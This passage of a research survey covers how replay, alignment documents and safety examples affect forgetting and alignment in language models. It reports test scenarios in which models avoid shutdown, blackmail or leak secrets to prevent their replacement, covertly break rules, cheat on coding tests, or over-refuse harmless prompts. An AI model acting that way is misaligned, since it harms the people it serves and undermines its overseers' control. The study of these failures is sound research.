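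Abbes and colleagues also tested gradient alignment, which steers training towards parameters where the gradients of different batches agree. Their method, Reptile, lets the optimizer take 500 ordinary steps and then keeps only a tenth of the movement:

θ ← θ_old + 0.1 · (θ_new − θ_old)

For small learning rates, this approximately minimises the usual loss minus a multiple of the inner products between the batches' gradients. It therefore favours agreement between the gradients of old and new data, whereas Dherin calculated that ordinary training on mixed batches has a slight bias towards conflict. The extra computation is negligible.

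Combining replay with Reptile worked better than using either alone. On three tests of common sense and medical knowledge, the 560-million-parameter model averaged 65.4 with Reptile alone, 66.4 with 25% replay alone and 67.5 with both. Joint training, on all three languages in random order from the start, gave 67.3. For the 6-billion-parameter model, the combination scored 76.8 and joint training scored 72.6, which the paper calls unexpected. This result is weak evidence against i.i.d. training, because replay runs do extra computation on old text and because the combination brought no substantial average gain at a billion parameters.

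Replaying a fixed share of earlier data doesn't take into account which knowledge is most easily forgotten. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted models to legal text and to German, and found that the models forgot some categories of general knowledge much more than others. Fixed replay reduced forgetting in every category, but the most vulnerable categories were still the most damaged.

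The paper's alternative selects each batch from a pool of old and new examples. A new example's score is how much higher the model's loss on it is than the loss of a specialist model trained only on new data. An old example's score is how much the model's loss on it has risen since training on the new data began. The highest-scoring half of the pool forms the batch. At first, loss has not risen on any old example, so training uses almost only new data. Replay increases as the model begins to forget.

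When a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on legal text, its general loss rose by 0.071 with this method and by 0.125 with 10% fixed replay, though it learned the new text equally well either way. Its average score on knowledge and reasoning tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. In the German run, replay settled at an overall share of 24% and protected the vulnerable categories much better than a fixed share of 32% did. The method needs the specialist model and an extra forward pass over every candidate. It also repairs only losses that the stored examples can reveal, so a trainer would have to store examples of a rare behaviour in advance to detect that the behaviour was fading.

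### Replay as a help to the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can improve performance on the new task itself, even though old examples take up training steps that could go to new data. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens. Only 4 million of these were distinct target data (mathematics, code or instruction following), and the rest was general web text. In the baseline, all the target data came at the end. In the replay runs, they used web text for a fraction of the final stage's steps and shortened the first stage to keep the total the same.

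Kotha and Liang express the gains as data efficiency. A value of 2 means the baseline would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss on held-out target text. They tested replay in fine-tuning, where the learning rate and the optimizer restart, and in midtraining, where one learning-rate schedule covers both stages. In a further search, they also moved some of the target data into the first stage.

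| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in midtraining | Midtraining, with target data also allowed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (Flan) | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics (FineMath) | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code (StarCoder) | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The midtraining figures are relative to a stronger baseline. Changing the learning-rate schedule and keeping the optimizer's state had already improved data efficiency by a factor of 2.8 to 9.9, more than replay did.

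Replaying web text can help when target data is scarce, even though the mixture objective suggests that it should pull the model away from the target. That argument assumes unlimited target data. With only 4 million target tokens, the model sees the same data repeatedly and begins to memorise it, and Kotha and Liang suspect that web text limits this overfitting. They also observed a brief instability at the start of fine-tuning that replay slightly reduces. When three quarters of the target data was already in the first stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

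The effect also appeared in models with 8 billion parameters. Mixing general instruction data into training on web navigation improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, and mixing English-heavy web text into training on Basque improved question answering by up to 2%. Good alignment examples are often scarce too, so adding general data might make an alignment stage more effective as well as reduce forgetting. None of these experiments tested this.

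### Replay and early exposure

The last column of the table suggests that replay at the end is no substitute for including the target data early. Larger experiments support this. Researchers pretrained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, they mixed in a specialised dataset of 300 million tokens, covering symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs, as 0.1% to 5% of the total. They then trained every model on its specialised dataset alone until its test loss stopped improving.

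Early exposure lowered the final loss on the specialised data by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. For music, the model needed 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens to match the best result without early exposure. The models with early exposure also forgot less general text during fine-tuning, because they started closer to the target and needed to change less.

The researchers then added 10% or 20% general text to the music fine-tuning data. Replay at 10% helped the models that had not seen music in pretraining, but they still did clearly worse than models that had seen it and were fine-tuned without replay. General text in fine-tuning seems to slow overfitting, while specialised text in pretraining seems to affect what the model has learned before fine-tuning begins.

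Repetition limits the benefit of early exposure. At a 5% share, the model saw the 300 million tokens about 33 times, and the surrounding general text limited overfitting. Datasets of 3 million or 30 million tokens gave smaller gains in long runs and sometimes made the result worse. Mixing the 30-million-token set into only the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than adding it earlier. The best share also fell as runs got longer, from 10% in runs of under 30 billion tokens to 2% in the longest.

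### Replay text that the model writes itself

A language model can produce an approximation of its own training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, froze a copy of the model before each new task, gave it only a marker for the start of a text, and let it write. The training loss was then

L_new + λ · L_replay

with λ setting the strength of the protection. They tried two versions of L_replay. One is the ordinary next-token loss on the replay text. The other is a KL penalty like the one described earlier, except that its average runs over the frozen model's probabilities instead of the current model's.

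If the frozen model generated the text, the KL penalty and the next-token loss have the same gradient on average, because their expected values differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the current model. The KL penalty is less noisy because it uses the probabilities of every possible token at each position, while the next-token loss uses only one sampled token.

In a toy test, a 2-million-parameter model learned four number tasks, such as adding and sorting, one after another. Without replay, it forgot each task as it learned the next, but it forgot none when it replayed text it had generated itself. A 205-million-parameter model that moved from educational web pages to mathematics also forgot very little with replay, and its own generated text worked as well as the real pretraining data.

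The two losses gave different results when the replay text was not written by the model itself. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. With the KL penalty, replaying either the model's own text or pretraining data from Olmo 3 almost eliminated forgetting. With the next-token loss, replaying the Olmo data caused more forgetting than no replay at all. This is probably because the next-token loss trains the model to imitate the Olmo documents, which is a second new task, while the KL penalty only keeps the model's predictions on them from changing.

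### The limit set by capacity

Replay cannot increase how much a model can store. Language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters holds at most about 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of this size mainly on English text, then fine-tuned it on Spanish with a KL penalty. When pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, the model learned Spanish without getting worse at English. When pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, it had nearly reached its capacity, and each improvement in Spanish made its English worse. A strong penalty then protected English only by preventing the model from reaching the target loss in Spanish.

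This lower bound on forgetting was found in experiments rather than proved, and most of the models tested had at most 46 million parameters. It is consistent with the earlier contrast between one and two parameters, in which a small share of old data prevented forgetting only if the new task did not fully determine the parameters. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model saw about 840 pretraining tokens per parameter, and some small commercial-style models see up to 60,000. Replay is therefore least likely to work without a tradeoff in small models trained for a long time.

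When a model has spare capacity, replay can reduce the compute needed for training. Low learning rates reduce forgetting but need proportionally more steps. Marek and colleagues found that replay allowed a high learning rate without the usual forgetting.

### When replay increases forgetting

Replaying true, noiseless examples of an old task can make a model worse at that task. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear regression, in the setting of Evron and colleagues where one set of parameters solves every task. A three-parameter example shows how. The first task contains two inputs, x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (⅔, ⅓, ⅔), and the second task contains x₃ = (0, 0, 1). x₁ and x₃ are at right angles, and x₂ has a component along each.

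Suppose that after the first task the model's parameters differ from the correct ones by (0, 2, −1), which gives no error on x₁ or x₂. Fitting x₃ alone changes the difference to (0, 2, 0), which leaves x₁ correct but gives x₂ a squared error of 0.44. If the trainer replays x₂ alongside x₃, the nearest solution has a difference of (−0.8, 1.6, 0). Now x₂ is correct, but x₁, which was not replayed, has a squared error of 0.64, larger than the error on x₂ without replay.

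Replay does more damage if the example it leaves out is common. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues constructed sequences of T tasks in which x₁ appears in all but the last task and x₂ in only one. Without replay, average forgetting shrinks like 1/T, but replaying x₂ keeps it above a fixed level however long the sequence is. For some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples also increases forgetting on average, even when the number of replayed examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

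Replay can increase forgetting when the replayed examples cover only part of the old task and the two tasks are related in an unfavourable way. A few replayed examples can increase a small angle between two regression tasks' sets of solutions towards 45°, where forgetting peaks. If every angle between the sets is above 45°, replay does no harm on average over possible correct answers. It also does no harm if the model would have forgotten nothing without it. Replaying enough examples to fully determine the old task eliminates forgetting.

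Small neural networks showed the same pattern. One network learned to tell handwritten 0s from 6s and then 1s from 7s. Replaying two old images increased forgetting, but replaying four or more reduced it. When the tasks were instead to tell 0s from 1s and then 6s from 7s, even the smallest amount of replay reduced forgetting.

This problem is unlikely with a replay stream of hundreds of thousands of varied tokens, but more likely with a handful of alignment examples. If a developer replays refusals of one kind of request, the update that preserves those refusals could shift the error to other kinds of request, and a test on the replayed kind would show only the improvement.

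### From loss and skills to behaviour

Loss on general text is a poor measure of whether a model has kept a disposition that appears in few places. Suppose one example in 10,000 contains a harmful request, every answer is 500 tokens long, and the first token decides whether the model refuses. If the probability of refusing falls from 99% to 50%, the loss on that token rises by 0.68, but the average loss over all answer tokens rises by only about 0.00000014. The smallest loss changes in the replay experiments were around a hundred thousand times larger, so a model could lose half its refusals without a noticeable rise in average loss.

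Replaying general text may not protect a disposition such as honesty under pressure. The gradients for encyclopedia articles and for honesty under pressure could have an inner product close to zero, so that training on the articles would do almost nothing for honesty. The new data might also teach dishonesty, which the articles would not contradict. Replaying safety data is a more direct remedy. Replaying text that the model generates from a start marker has the same problem as replaying general text, because Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced documents that resembled pretraining data, such as a medical abstract and Python code, instead of conversations.

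Even for skills, the loss on replayed text can be a poor measure of forgetting. Thede and colleagues had no access to the Qwen models' pretraining data, so they replayed Nemotron's. After training on legal text, general loss rose by 0.031 with their method and by 0.075 with 10% fixed replay. But the method's advantage on knowledge and reasoning tests was smaller than for Nemotron with its own data. They attribute the smaller advantage to replay text that did not track Qwen's abilities closely.

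*Head collapse, features stay* reports that very small replay buffers preserve a network's internal features for old tasks, but that preserving its outputs takes much larger ones. By analogy, a language model could stop refusing harmful requests while still being able to distinguish them from harmless ones. Such a model might be easy to repair, but it would be unsafe to deploy until then.

Drayson's report is unusual in measuring harmful behavior as well as skill. On AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents, the adapted model, Jupiter-N, had a harm score of 73.4% with reasoning switched off, against 78.6% for the original model. With reasoning on, the scores were 53.8% and 55.4%. The adaptation did not make the model more harmful on this test, although both versions scored high. It is unknown whether replay helped, because the evaluation compares Jupiter-N only with the original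 model and not with a version trained without the replay data.

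## Alignment documents in pretraining and midtraining

Developers can also teach intended behaviour during pretraining and midtraining, when a model learns most of what it knows. One early attempt added labels to the pretraining text without otherwise changing it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and used an automatic scorer to rate every sentence or line of code. They ran separate experiments on offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and code that breaks Python's style guide.

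Their most reliable method, conditional training, placed a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment according to its score. The model still trained on the bad text but learned to predict it only after the bad marker. When the researchers started the finished model's text with the good marker, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Removing the bad documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced capability more than any other method.

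Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing feedback only after ordinary pretraining on the first 50% or 90% of the tokens. On personal information, the misalignment score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the last half and 0.0023 in the last tenth. The model with feedback throughout also resisted adversarial prompts better, taking ten rounds to reach the score that a late-trained model reached after one. But starting earlier also meant more labelled text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

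### Documents about well-behaved AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether models behave the way their training data describes AIs as behaving. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model received this data unchanged. For another, a filter removed most discussion of AI. Two more received the unchanged data plus synthetic documents, at about 1% of the tokens, that showed AIs behaving either well or badly. (The full collection of both kinds came to about 11 billion tokens.)

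The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal for an AI, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the researchers had generated matching documents, with an average of about 2,800 aligned ones for each. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which they based on textbook material about AI safety. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

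| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The drop from 40% to 6% also shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios, although the two sets had the same format and covered similar dangers.

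All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. About 7% of the fine-tuning conversations were safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with unchanged data. Fine-tuning had made the model with aligned documents slightly worse than its base model. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples, which dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, and the documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking.

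They also tried adding the documents late. One version included 500 million tokens of them only in midtraining, the last 9% of base training. Another trained for an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half from the documents and half replayed from the midtraining data. Each version used about an eleventh as many document tokens as the original. Before post-training, late documents changed behaviour more than documents spread throughout. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% with documents throughout and 15.2% with documents only in the extra billion tokens. It therefore seems that a developer who already has a base model can get most of the benefit without repeating the pretraining run, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

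The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% with documents throughout training, and to 47% with either late version. Some scores fell more than the average. With documents throughout, accuracy dropped from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of physical common sense. Tice and colleagues ran each version only once, so part of this may be chance.

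### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI tried the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another trained on the same number of misaligned documents. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

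On the scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on aligned documents scored best and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The gaps between the three models were smaller than in the original study, partly because all three scored high, and were even smaller on the textbook scenarios.

The models did not rank in the same order on seven chat tests, which included following OpenAI's written rules, deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic, and blackmail. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The aligned-document model did better on blackmail, and the misaligned-document model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the model trained without the documents. On agentic tests of covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the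 three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The documents formed a separate stage with no other data mixed in, and they did not return during reinforcement learning. The share of alignment documents in a stage varied widely between the two studies:

| Version | Document tokens | Share of the stage's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% |
| Tice and colleagues, midtraining only | 500 million | 1% |
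| Tice and colleagues, extra billion tokens | 500 million | 50% |
| OpenAI | 340 million | 100% |

Tice and colleagues mixed other text into the document stage, but they did not replay the documents in later stages either. Neither study compared training on the same documents with and without mixing, so their disagreement is not evidence for or against mixing.

Forgetting probably doesn't explain OpenAI's result, because the difference on the original scenarios survived reinforcement learning. The model seems to have kept what it learned without applying it to agentic work. This may be because it learned from fictional stories, and demonstrations or discussions of the rules might carry over better. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that the documents came too late. The experiment's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

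To explain why the misaligned documents helped, OpenAI hypothesises that documents of either kind make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently in reinforcement learning. Another possibility is that the documents teach a model to recognise alignment tests, which would improve its scores more than its conduct. In a similarly puzzling result from the original study, misaligned documents made the base model worse on the matching scenarios, but after post-training that model was better aligned than the one trained on unchanged data.

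The original researchers took a more favourable view of OpenAI's results. They emphasised that the effect had survived heavy reinforcement learning in situations close to the documents, without reducing capability, and that results had improved on some of the scheming tests most like the documents. They accepted that agentic behaviour had not broadly improved and that the effect of descriptions may be harder to carry over to it. They concluded that most of the effect came from making alignment concepts salient, rather than from giving the model a particular character. The dataset had taken about three days to make, and they expected better ones to have a larger effect. They may be right, but their conclusion about salience weakens the original idea that a model becomes what its documents describe.

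### Documents that explain the rules

Li and colleagues instead used documents to control what a model learns from later demonstrations. In a toy experiment, they first trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents about an assistant's cheese preferences. One set explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other copy took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

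They then tested the method on harmful behaviour by agents. In each scenario, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The documents discussed a specification that explains, among other things, why fear of being shut down leads to bad judgment. The demonstrations were ordinary conversations with one question, one answer and no tools.

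With both documents and demonstrations, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Demonstrations with reasoning, but no documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to the combination. With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a given result. However, when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on many more demonstrations with reasoning, its rate of harmful actions fell to nearly zero without the documents, so the documents may help less in pipelines with a lot of reasoning training.

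Anthropic reports a similar benefit for Claude models. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate in its test from 65% to 19%. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe, so they had not fully applied the documents to themselves.

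Anthropic's improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's mostly did not outside the original scenarios. However, Anthropic's training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct solutions. In the successful experiments by Anthropic and by Li and colleagues, later training reinforced what the documents taught. These results are good evidence that documents and later alignment examples complement each other, but weaker evidence that documents can protect a model by themselves.

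### How later data can override the documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of that protection. It uses a fictional world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can choose the cheapest crew, or follow a charter that assigns work by qualifications and by which crews have had the fewest jobs. Models with up to 110 billion parameters trained on documents describing one policy or the other, mixed in equal parts with replayed pretraining data.

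The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both policies led to the same crew. In test cases where the policies called for different crews, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on charter documents and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on profit documents. As in the cheese experiment, the documents had determined which of two motives the model learned from ambiguous examples.

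A small amount of contrary data undid this effect. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with cases that favoured profit. The model with charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having trained on 190 million tokens about it. In the reverse experiment, making 2% of the assignments charter cases reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the first model still stated the charter's rules correctly and said it preferred them to profit about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

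The two-parameter model of training suggests why so few examples could matter. Either motive fits the ambiguous assignments perfectly, so a small share of conflicting cases can determine which one the model learns. A few bad examples can therefore change the outcome of training just as a few alignment examples can. Adding charter cases to the fine-tuning data might counteract the bad examples, but when Baines and colleagues used 10% charter cases, 10% profit cases and 80% ambiguous ones, both motives still weakened.

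They also tested whether documents could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The fine-tuning cases covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents only described these clauses instead of showing an AI following them, which is discouraging for rules that developers can't demonstrate anywhere. But the invented task is simple, most conditions had only one training run, and real values may have more support in pretraining data than the rules of a fictional shipping office.

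The subject of later training data may affect whether a model keeps values it learned earlier, even when the data doesn't deliberately conflict with them. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals, then fine-tuned it on either general helpfulness or coding. Its score on a test of concern for animals was 60% before fine-tuning, 36% after the helpfulness data and 65% after the coding data. The main comparison used only 30 questions. It also didn't include a model trained without the compassion documents, so the drop could reflect a general change in how the model answers as well as the loss of a particular value.

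Developers can also write documents in advance to prepare a model for bad data they expect it to be trained on later. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a word for a special mode in which AIs may misbehave. They trained models on 300 million tokens of documents explaining the word, mixed with 300 million replayed tokens, then fine-tuned them on risky financial, medical and sports advice with a prompt that placed them in this mode. Outside the mode, a 120-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers on broader tests 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model trained without the documents. The method did not work reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion parameters, and it was no better overall than describing the bad behaviour in the fine-tuning prompts.

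### When to introduce safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the point during pretraining at which they introduced safety data. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding the safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. This data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and, in some runs, harmful text with a marker inserted. Until the safety data was added, the models saw only text classed as safe. One model saw only such text throughout training.

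The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated answers. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% complied least with harmful requests, and the one trained only on safe text complied most. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model that started at 20% was safest. But when a search procedure discarded continuations likely to lead to the harm marker, starting from the beginning worked best, probably because the model had more training in linking the marker to harmful text.

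Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that amount alone can't explain their results, since the models with the most safety data were not always the safest. A later start also meant a longer period without harmful text, which is another confound. The experiments therefore compare whole curricula and do not isolate the effect of moving the same documents to a different point in training.

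Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to isolating the effect of timing. They had a language model write short first-person reflections, based on a constitution, on about 10% of the pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and added about 0.55% to the training data. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on them throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, while another was trained on the same reflections only in the final stage. The tokens that counted towards the loss were exactly the same for both models.

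Including reflections from the start of training improved the model's values more than adding them only in the final stage. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the model that saw them from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. It also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, these gaps were only about 4 and 7 points, so small trials may understate the benefit of starting early. For resisting attempts to extract harmful answers, however, reflections in the final stage alone worked at least as well as reflections throughout.

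This qualifies the finding by Tice and colleagues that late documents capture most of the benefit. Their scenarios closely resembled the documents, while early reflections had their largest advantage on unfamiliar dilemmas. The data also differed in form, since the assistant practices its own judgment in a first-person reflection, while a story describes someone else's. The advantage on dilemmas appeared only when the answers used in later fine-tuning expressed the same values in a similar first-person style.

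Starting early also did not remove the need for mixing later. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Success rates for one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and models with early reflections had no clear protection. Those models kept their lead on values, but at a lower level. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier fine-tuning data returned the success rate to about 2% for every model, and scores on the constitution and the dilemmas largely recovered.

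## Alignment examples in supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can make it less safe. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 on mathematics problems. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the model gave harmful answers to 10.5% of the requests before fine-tuning, 21.5% after 3,000 steps and 22.9% after 7,000.

How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning depends partly on settings that users choose for other reasons. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, including translation and medical questions. A learning rate ten times higher usually improved accuracy on the task but also led to a much larger rise in harmful answers. A user who tunes only for accuracy could therefore weaken a model's safety training without noticing.

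The obvious remedy is to mix alignment examples into the task data. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to repeat this experiment many times, so they have studied both which examples work and how many a developer needs.

### A few hundred safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. The safety examples came from harmful questions that people had written to probe a chatbot. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe answer, usually a refusal. The main model, LLaMA 7B, had no earlier safety training, so the experiment tested whether a small share of examples could teach safe behaviour rather than preserve it.

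Without safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 100 safety examples reduced harm, and adding 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the examples in the mixture) reduced it substantially. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 0.6 points.

With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds. Researchers now usually call this over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues suspect the cause was that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. A model that refuses whenever it sees a violent word would have a low loss on such data, because hardly any example contradicts that rule.

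Fine-tuning data needs harmless examples alongside refusals, but including them doesn't remove the tradeoff between refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones. *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery* describes 130 training runs with five models. Fine-tuning on refusals alone made the models refuse almost everything. Models trained on mixed data refused 90% to 93% of unsafe prompts, but also 14% to 23% of harmless ones, even after careful tuning of the mixing ratio, the order of the data and the stopping point.

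Bianchi and colleagues also found that small differences in wording mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, obeyed harmful instructions, such as a request to write a guide to doing so, more often than models trained to refuse those instructions. A few hundred examples can thus teach a model to refuse, but not equally well in every format.

### Choosing which refusals to add

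Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the same safety dataset to test which examples help most. They sorted the examples into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. When they added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests helped most.

Their main selection rule keeps only refusals of harmful requests, then draws equal numbers from each category of harm. They tested it on Llama 2 7B with 20,000 general instructions. Without safety examples, the model had a harm score of 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4, and it gave unsafe answers to about 58% of adversarial prompts (the attack success rate).

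| Safety examples added | Harm score, random choice | Harm score, balanced refusals | Attack success, random choice | Attack success, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection helped most at around 150 examples and made little difference by 1,000. Another rule is to pick the refusals most similar to known examples of each category of harm. With 100 examples, or 0.5% of the size of the task data (the abstract gives 0.05%), this rule cut the harm score by 41%. It did slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100, so small differences between the rules are weak evidence that one is better.

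Zhang and colleagues instead proposed that an example teaches little if the model already behaves as the example shows. They gave each of three models harmful prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset, and separated the prompts it refused from those it answered. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal and fine-tuned each model on one group or the other. In all three, training on the prompts the model had answered led to fewer harmful answers than training on those it had refused, as one would expect from the gradient analysis of mixing.

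DataRx turns this idea into a ranking. It starts with 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, all in response to harmful requests. For each layer of the network, it averages the hidden states (the numbers that the layer computes) of each group, which gives a refusal centre C_r and a compliance centre C_c. Any pair of a prompt and an answer then gets a refusal score:

R = average over layers of [cos(h, C_r) − cos(h, C_c)]

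Here h is the hidden state at the end of the answer, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The value of a candidate example is

R(safe answer in the dataset) − R(the model's own answer to the same prompt)

The two scores are similar if the model already refuses and far apart if it complies, so examples where it complies rank higher.

For every 100 task examples, Zhang and colleagues added one safety example from either Aegis or BeaverTails, another public dataset. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

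| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, DataRx | Aegis, random | Aegis, DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made every model less safe than adding no safety data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. Many of the dataset's answers are also not refusals, and these may teach a model to engage with harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues applied Pham and colleagues' rule of balanced refusals to BeaverTails, Llama 3's rate fell from 59.2% to 27.9%. Keeping only refusals therefore reversed most of the loss in safety, and ranking them by what the model lacked reversed the rest.

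For Llama 3 and Mistral, a random sample from Aegis worked better than the best selection from BeaverTails, so selecting examples from BeaverTails did not make up for the difference between the datasets. In a separate test on mathematics, models that became safer generally also refused more harmless prompts, so DataRx does not avoid the tradeoff that Bianchi and colleagues found.

### Safety data from the model itself

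The data most likely to preserve a model's safety training are the examples it was originally trained on, but companies rarely release them, even for models with public weights. In GR-SAP, the model writes a substitute. It generates requests on safety topics from a prompt template and then answers them. Fang and colleagues remove requests that are trivial, garbled, repetitive or off topic, and use a separate safety classifier to find harmful answers.

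Their mathematical argument for this substitute splits its divergence from the original data into two parts:

D(original ‖ generated) = D(original prompts ‖ generated prompts) + average over original prompts of D(original answers ‖ model's answers)

D is the KL divergence. The first part is small if the model writes requests similar to the original ones, and the second is small if it answers them as intended in its safety training. Fang and colleagues argue that both are small in practice.

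The second condition often fails. Llama 3, for example, agreed to describe a murder in vivid detail for a crime novel, and the classifier counted the answer as unsafe. GR-SAP replaces such answers with safe ones and, if there are enough of these difficult cases, makes them half of the safety data.

Correcting the unsafe answers accounts for nearly all of the benefit in Llama 3. Fang and colleagues made safety data 10% of the examples and averaged the results over five tasks and four sets of harmful requests. Llama 3 gave harmful answers 6.3% of the time without safety data and 5.9% with its own unedited data. Removing the unsafe answers from that data lowered the rate to 5.0%, while correcting them lowered it to 0.6%. This supports Zhang and colleagues' finding that the most useful examples are those the model gets wrong.

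The method also lowered the harmful rate in the other models, from 16.4% to 10.7% in Qwen2.5 and from 45.5% to 13.7% in Mistral. Task accuracy mostly changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's fell from 82% to 73% on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, and from 57% to 53% on medical questions.

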